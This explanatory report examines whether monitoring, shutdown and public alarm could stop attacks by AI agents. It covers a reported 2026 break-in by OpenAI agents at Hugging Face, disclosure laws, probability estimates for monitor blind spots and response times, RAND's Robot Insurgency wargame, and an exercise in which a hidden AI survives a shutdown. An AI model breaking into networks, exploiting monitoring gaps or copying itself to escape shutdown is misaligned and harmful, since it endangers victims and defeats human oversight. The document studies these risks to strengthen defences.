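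Opposition to data centres is different from fear of an AI attack. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centres or related construction. In a survey of 1,000 adults that the researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 65 per cent opposed data centres in their own communities. Asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Another 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists candidates' main AI themes as lost jobs, rising bills and children's safety.

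Some of this may reflect fear of AI itself. Data centres are among the few parts of the AI industry that people can see, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that the centres represent voters' anxiety about being replaced. Politicians still have to interpret what the vote was for. A moratorium on data centres might slow AI development somewhat, but it wouldn't help anyone detect an agent that had broken into a hospital's network.

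Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats by the time it published had records that favoured faster AI adoption. That would be good evidence of an AI backlash if most of the Republicans who kept their seats had different records. Newsweek's scores for all members, which may be more useful, show that the two parties' lawmakers were close on AI safety on average but far apart on data centres, where Republicans scored 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). If these scores are accurate, a bill about stopping dangerous systems may have a better chance of bipartisan support than one about where companies can build data centres.

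### Whether alarm is working

The encouraging reading is that a single incident with little lasting damage prompted a broad response in under five months. OpenAI expanded its monitoring, wrote a rule for stopping suspicious runs and built a central switch. Federal agencies published practices for incidents of this kind. Members of both parties wrote bills, and after the election at least two dozen House members formed a caucus on AI safety. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the caucus also plans to respond rapidly to AI incidents, using its members' contacts to work out the causes and advise Congress.

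This is not slow by historical standards. By 4 December, 141 days had passed since Hugging Face's disclosure. If Congress took as long as it did over the 1938 drug law, which followed more than 100 deaths in 1937, it would finish in late March 2027.

This record can be read as discouraging, since nearly all the finished measures are voluntary and the binding federal ones are unfinished. The Associated Press found in December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final law. They also hadn't agreed on whether it should override state laws, the question that had divided them over data breaches.

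With their new majorities, Democrats can hold hearings more easily than they can pass laws. They have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house. If everyone voted and every Democrat was in favour, that would require 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Kennedy's remark about his colleagues' appetite suggests that it would be hard to get 11 Republican senators.

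House Republicans hope to pass a bill of their own before they lose control, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill is based on work by Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, and would give a federal AI standards centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is revising that act to add stricter reporting and wants it to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte hasn't agreed to her changes. Which version passes matters because a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws could leave people with less protection than they had before the alarm.

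Other AI issues also compete for attention. In November a scandal over the chief executive of Nvidia and a suspected Chinese spy made chip exports a higher priority, and lawmakers tried to attach new export limits to the annual defence bill. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with the effect of data centres on electricity bills. Both issues may deserve action, but acting on them would not shorten the time it takes to notice or stop an attack. The structure of Congress is another obstacle. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

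The two readings mostly describe different organisations. At OpenAI, public alarm led to action quickly, and a repeat of the July attack there now looks much less likely. But a company's response to its own failure protects others only if they copy it, and a developer that hasn't had a public incident has less reason to take on the burden. Binding rules are meant for that developer. They also stay in force after the alarm fades, whereas a company under pressure from rivals can drop a voluntary measure once people stop paying attention.

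The speed of legislation matters because the danger can grow before Congress acts. If open-weight models are still four to eight months behind the best hosted ones, they could match the abilities of the July agents between about November 2026 and March 2027. A law passed as quickly as the one in 1938 would come at the end of that period.

### Who has to disclose what

The 2026 response depended on the July attack becoming public, which happened because the victim noticed it and chose to publish. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later, though no law required it to. Without that disclosure, Anthropic's incidents might have come out much later, or not at all.

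An operator can tell the victim, the government or the public about an attack, and a duty to tell one of them doesn't necessarily help the others. A victim can fix the vulnerability in its system, and a government agency can look for patterns across companies. But only the public, or a journalist writing for it, can produce the kind of alarm the optimists are counting on.

California's 2025 law mostly concerns reporting to the government. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. When a developer loses control of a model, the incident counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test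 designed to bring out that behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, so OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have argued that the law didn't require the company to report it.

The reports are also exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office publishes only anonymous summaries. This makes companies more willing to be frank, but voters can't tell from the summaries which company had an incident. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to regulators. OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to them, but the public learned about it from Reuters.

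The United States has no equivalent federal duty, though several people have proposed one. The FRONTIER Act includes incident reporting. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which Crowell & Moring summarise, would have developers promptly report any material safety or security incident, including loss of control over an agent and the failure of a critical safeguard. Reporting wouldn't depend on injury, so the framework would probably have covered the July attack. A bill from Deborah Ross would set up voluntary reporting of flaws. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants reporting to be mandatory and the government to have the power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

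Whoever writes the final rule has to decide how serious an incident must be to count. A high threshold leaves out near misses, which can reveal a danger before it causes harm. With a low threshold, an agency could receive thousands of reports of agents that did something slightly odd, and its staff would have trouble spotting the serious ones. A low threshold might also lead a company to define its agents' limits more loosely so that they seldom exceeded them.

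Aviation has a partial solution, which also came from a missed warning. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential system through which pilots and others can report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and passes on the lessons.

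An AI version of aviation's incident reporting could let companies learn from one another's near misses without waiting for the public to become frightened. It would suit faults that every company wants to fix, such as a gap in a test environment. It would be less useful where the fix is expensive and a company would rather not adopt it. Pilots have a strong reason to report a dangerous approach, since they may have to fly it again next week. An AI company may bear little of the harm its agents do to others, so it would probably also need a legal duty to report, and someone with the power to check its records.

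## Estimating whether detection, shutdown and alarm would be enough

People who are fairly likely to succeed at each step of stopping an attack may still be unlikely to succeed at all of them. Nobody can measure that overall chance directly, so researchers estimate it using arithmetic, rehearsals, forecasts and formal models, each of which leaves out something important.

### Combining the steps

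Suppose people have to notice an attack, trace it, decide what to do, stop the system and deal with whatever continues afterwards. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time (an invented figure) and the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance overall, each would have to succeed about 98 per cent of the time.

The chance falls further if there is more than one attack. With three attacks, people would stop all of them only 21 per cent of the time. If public alarm halved the failure rate of every step after each attack, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the chance of stopping all three would rise to 40 per cent. But if attackers improved faster than defences, so that the failure rate doubled after each attack, the chance would be less than 2 per cent.

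Multiplying the probabilities of each step underestimates the chance of stopping an attack when people have more than one way to do it. In July, for example, Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents without first tracing whose they were. If an operator has a 59 per cent chance of stopping an attack and the victim has an independent 30 per cent chance, there is a 71 per cent chance that at least one of them will succeed.

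An attacker also has to get through several stages. Suppose an attack has ten, and at each one there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody notices. The chance of getting through all ten unnoticed is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, so the chance that somebody notices is about 89 per cent. This supports Timothy B. Lee's view that people would notice a secret army long before it was ready.

But that calculation assumes ten separate chances to notice. If a single monitor watches all ten stages, it may miss the whole attack, perhaps because the attack happens somewhere it doesn't cover. If there is a 15 per cent chance of this, the chance of noticing falls to 76 per cent (0.85 × 0.89). The 15 per cent is invented but plausible. Researchers from METR and Redwood estimated that between 6 and 25 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's strongest internal agents wasn't eligible for monitoring in July.

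There are several ways to improve on 76 per cent:

| Arrangement | Chance that somebody notices |
|---|---|
| One monitor, 15 per cent chance of blindness | 76 per cent |
| The same monitor, twice as likely to notice each stage | 84 per cent |
| Two monitors that are blind to the same attacks | 84 per cent |
| Two monitors whose failures are independent | 94 per cent |

If a hundred monitors all miss the same 15 per cent of attacks, together they can detect at most 85 per cent. A second monitor helps much more if it fails for different reasons. For the same reason, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that counting safeguards is less informative than examining what they depend on. Checks that share a model, a source of data or a mistaken assumption may fail together.

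OpenAI and Anthropic both ran hacking evaluations without their usual monitoring, for much the same reason. Someone who treated the two companies' safeguards as independent would have been too optimistic about those evaluations.

People also have to notice early enough to act. If noticing is useful only during the first five of the ten stages, the single monitor gives them a 57 per cent chance instead of 76.

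### A slow attack and a fast one

The incidents of 2026 supply enough figures to try out the timing condition, which requires the response to be faster than the harm.

The July attack was slow. It took about 76 hours to get from the open internet to Hugging Face's secrets. Treating this as the moment of irreversible damage is harsh, because Hugging Face could cancel stolen credentials. OpenAI took about 12 days to realise what had happened, but if it had responded as quickly as it did in September, it would have had roughly 73 hours to spare. Staff could have debated what to do for two more days and still acted in time.

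Suppose a fast attack does its damage in an hour, about as long as OpenAI's agent seems to have spent in the Australian Medicare portal. A response like September's would be far too slow, but OpenAI's current arrangements could be faster. With an alert after 15 minutes, the full 30 minutes that the company's rule allows and 35 seconds for Control Room, the response would take just under 46 minutes.

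| Attack and response | Notice and trace | Decide and stop | Total | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July attack, as it happened | 12 days | Too late to matter | More than 12 days | 76 hours |
| July attack, at September's speed | 15 minutes | 153 minutes | 168 minutes | 76 hours |
| One-hour attack, at September's speed | 15 minutes | 153 minutes | 168 minutes | 60 minutes |
| One-hour attack, with the 30-minute rule and Control Room | 15 minutes | 31 minutes | 46 minutes | 60 minutes |

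The outcome of the slow attack depends on noticing it, because OpenAI had days to spare for everything else. In the one-hour attack, the alert is equally prompt in both rows, so the outcome depends on how long people take to decide and to stop the attack. The margin is thin. In OpenAI's replay of the July records, the alert took about 30 minutes. With that delay, the response would take 60 minutes and 35 seconds, which is 35 seconds too long to stop a one-hour attack.

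If an attack takes only 10 minutes, an alert after 15 minutes comes too late to prevent the damage, however decisive the staff are. Only a barrier that works without human action, such as denying the agent a permission the attack requires, could prevent it.

Average response times can also mislead. Suppose a company responds in 46 minutes nine times out of ten, and in 168 minutes the tenth time because its automatic stop fails. Its average is 58 minutes, which sounds fast enough to stop an attack that takes an hour, but one such attack in ten would succeed.

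All these figures apply only if an operator catches its own agent and so has almost nothing to trace. When Hugging Face was the first to notice a break-in, nobody traced the agents to OpenAI until nine days after it happened. A government under attack might have to make its most important decisions during a delay like that.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND built such a delay into Robot Insurgency, a crisis exercise it ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the senior committee that advises the US president on national security. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The mix varied a lot between runs, with one official among twelve people in the third and eleven officials and no analysts in the fourth. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

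The exercise began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The players didn't know who was responsible, but they had to recommend a response and say how to prevent another attack. The game then moved forward a week, and the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals, and the agents didn't communicate.

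In all four runs, the players' response depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If they thought it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, particularly around Taiwan. If they thought it was terrorists, they wanted China in an international coalition. If they thought it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. Mobilising against a country while asking it for that kind of help would be very hard, so a wrong guess in the first week could undermine the response even if the players corrected it a week later.

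The players found some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government that had such measures ready could act during the week before it traced the attack, instead of spending all of that time working out who was to blame.

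However, the players lacked much of what they needed to carry these measures out. They wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but they didn't know which ones those were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Private companies own and run most of these machines, and some manufacturers are abroad. The players had no detailed response plan, no quick way to analyse the AI, and little idea how much harm their own emergency measures would do. In two of the runs they also worried about the public, first about panic and later about what people might do to defend themselves.

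Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible in RAND's scenario. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because RAND had decided beforehand that the agents would spread around the world before anyone identified them, however well the players did in the first week.

### An exercise in which people pulled the plug and lost

In another exercise, later described by one participant, the players did shut the AI down. It took place in Washington and was based on *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems rapidly overtake human abilities. The AI went rogue so openly that the players had the clearest warning they could have hoped for. They agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers, but took a few months to secure everything. By then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere, and the players largely agreed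 at the end that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and rebuild its power.

By the participant's account, the shutdown may have contributed to the defeat because the players also switched off every AI system that might have competed with the one in hiding. On timing, the players decided quickly enough, but the shutdown took months, much longer than the AI needed to copy itself.

The players judged the game a defeat when it ended, but nobody played out how the hidden AI would get from a few computers to control of the world, with most AI hardware unplugged and every government looking for it. A player who doubted that this was possible could have scored the same game as a victory. The story is also one person's recollection, so it's hard to know how much the organisers' choices shaped the ending.

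Role-plays are poor evidence about how often people would succeed. Even if all four of RAND's runs had ended in clear defeat, people could still have an even chance of winning, because a team that wins half its games loses four in a row one time in 16. RAND's four runs also shared a scenario. Players don't face the pressures of money, sleeplessness and blame, and they know something dramatic is about to happen, which makes them more alert than an engineer on an ordinary night shift.

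An exercise can reveal a missing tool. RAND's players asked for a list of the systems they should disconnect first, and there wasn't one. A government can write such a list whatever it thinks of the scenario.

### What forecasters expected

Another approach is to ask people with good judgement for a probability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were experts on particular dangers, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects. They worked in teams from June to October and tried to change one another's minds. Since nobody can check a forecast about 2100 yet, the organisers scored long-range forecasts partly by how well each person predicted what the others would say.

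The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 3 per cent chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

Forecasters disagreed partly about how people would respond. Some thought that people would see the risk of putting an AI in charge of critical systems and decide not to, that regulation would work, or that the world's armed forces would attack an AI that tried to build up its own industry. Others expected people to hand over control because it would be much more efficient. They also thought that if AI advanced very suddenly, nobody would have time to take control back.

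The institute then tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The participants read background material and debated online. Every two weeks they also met an opponent by video, and each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

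The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median forecast of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse that lasted at least a million years. The groups understood each other's arguments fairly well, so more explaining probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

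Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for it, and how well society would respond. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them said one reason was that politicians and the public had responded to GPT-4 by taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. One of the three went from 60 to 30 per cent.

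These forecasts already allow for people's efforts to stop an attack, so lowering the 20 per cent figure because somebody might intervene would count those efforts twice. It's also hard to explain the gap between the groups only by different views of how well people would respond. Suppose both groups thought there was a 30 per cent chance of an attack that would cause an existential catastrophe unless people stopped it. The concerned group's 20 per cent would then imply that people fail to stop it two times out of three, and the sceptics' 0.12 per cent that they fail one time in 250. The groups must also have disagreed about how likely such an attack is.

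The sceptics still gave a median 30 per cent chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, against 40 per cent for the concerned group. Such outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. The sceptics expected the danger to come much later, which would leave more time to prepare. They also thought that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds more than theory would. One of the most useful tests the two groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would show by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them.

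The medians are not a survey of informed opinion. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended many of the concerned participants. The forecasts also predate the incidents of 2026.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 shorter-range questions out of the tournament's 172 have resolved, and both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

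This doesn't settle the argument in favour of the people who were worried, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. That was partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy so far and their view of the long-term risks.

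Underestimating AI progress probably explains only part of the sceptics' low estimates. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The comparison is rough, because only about 20 experts answered and the second question didn't specify that AI had to be the cause. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what would happen once such systems exist, and nobody has a track record of predicting that.

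People also may not be able to express such small probabilities reliably. When the researchers asked members of the public how likely human extinction was, the median answer was either 5 per cent or one in 15 million, depending on the wording of the question.

### Splitting the ability to intervene into parts

Formal models don't give a better number, but they can help to identify what somebody would need to measure. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the ability to intervene into six parts:

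- whether responders can locate the harmful process
- whether they can observe what it is doing
- whether someone with the authority to act is available
- whether they can isolate or interrupt it
- how much important services depend on it
- whether an independent fallback could take over

In July, OpenAI had the authority and the means to stop its agents, but it wasn't observing them. A hospital might see that its system is faulty and be able to switch it off, but have no other way to treat its patients. When people talk simply of an off switch, they most often leave out the last two parts.

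A single score for all six would mislead. Suppose a company has a 95 per cent chance of stopping an agent once it notices a problem, but only a 5 per cent chance of noticing. The average is 50 per cent, but its chance of both noticing and stopping the agent is less than 5 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki give no formula for combining the parts and no data for estimating them.

They also describe a slower version of the timing condition, called control lag, in which consequential changes to AI systems come faster than people can assess them and adapt their safeguards. If a company upgrades its agents every three months and a regulator needs nine months to respond, the regulator's rules will be about three upgrades out of date. This doesn't guarantee a failure, because the old rules may cover the new agents or the company may wait. But alarm could keep leading to good safeguards for systems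 that companies have already replaced.

For research, Sienicki and Sienicki suggest replacing the question of whether AI will cause extinction with narrower ones. How often do people detect a particular dangerous behaviour in time? When they do, how often do they stop it? If they fail, how often can society recover? The answers fit together as

chance of avoiding lasting harm = *ds* + (1 − *ds*) × *r*,

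where *d* is the chance of timely detection, *s* the chance of stopping an attack that people have detected in time, and *r* the chance of recovering if they don't stop it. With *d* at 76 per cent, *s* at 80 and *r* at 50 (all invented), the result is 80 per cent. Without any chance of recovery, it would be 61 per cent.

This improves on multiplying five equal steps because it doesn't assume that the steps are independent. If the attacks that people detect late are also the hardest to recover from, researchers would find a lower value of *r* for them. Relevant data is hard to get, though. The recovery rate from small incidents is weak evidence about recovery from a global one, and detection rates for today's agents may not apply to more capable agents.

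### Learning from accident analysis

Engineers in dangerous industries have had a similar problem for decades, since they can't wait for hundreds of disasters to find out what causes them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts one of these engineers' methods to AI. The method treats safety as a control problem, in which a controller gives commands to a process and receives information back. An accident can happen even if every component works as designed, because the components may interact badly.

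In this method, a command can be unsafe in four ways, and all of them can apply to an order to stop an AI:

| What goes wrong | How it could happen with a stop order |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | Staff decide that a real alert is harmless |
| Somebody gives it needlessly | A false alarm halts a system that a hospital needs |
| It comes at the wrong time | People argue until the damage is done |
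| It lasts for the wrong time | The operator restarts the system before fixing the fault |

Barrett and colleagues then look for the reasons behind each failure. People may know they should switch a system off but be unwilling to, because their income, services or reputations depend on it. They may also be too slow to react to the system, and so have to predict what it will do. Prediction is difficult when the system is complex, and more so if it is working against them.

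The timing problem applies to safeguards as well as stop orders. After a few years without an accident, a company may conclude that its precautions were unnecessary and relax them, even if it was only lucky. If the chance of a serious accident were 10 per cent each year, a company would still have a 59 per cent chance of getting through five years without one. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits, and checks whenever a system changes, so that people discover weakening controls before an accident happens. This could help keep precautions in place after public alarm has faded.

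Their method lists possible failures but gives no probabilities for them, and it can't guarantee that the list is complete. They worked it out in detail only for people directly controlling a system in everyday operation, and tried it on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They left interactions among several AI agents for later, so their analysis doesn't yet cover an incident like July's, in which hundreds of agents cooperated. They say it is an open question whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people.

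Operators could begin to estimate the missing probabilities with unannounced drills, in which testers imitate an attack and record whether staff notice and stop it. An operator that failed 14 per cent of drills would pass 20 in a row about one time in 20, so 20 successes can't rule out a failure rate that high with much confidence. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time, the operator would need about 300 successes in a row. Because testers can imitate only attacks they have thought of, even 300 drills couldn't measure the chance that every monitor would miss a new kind of attack.
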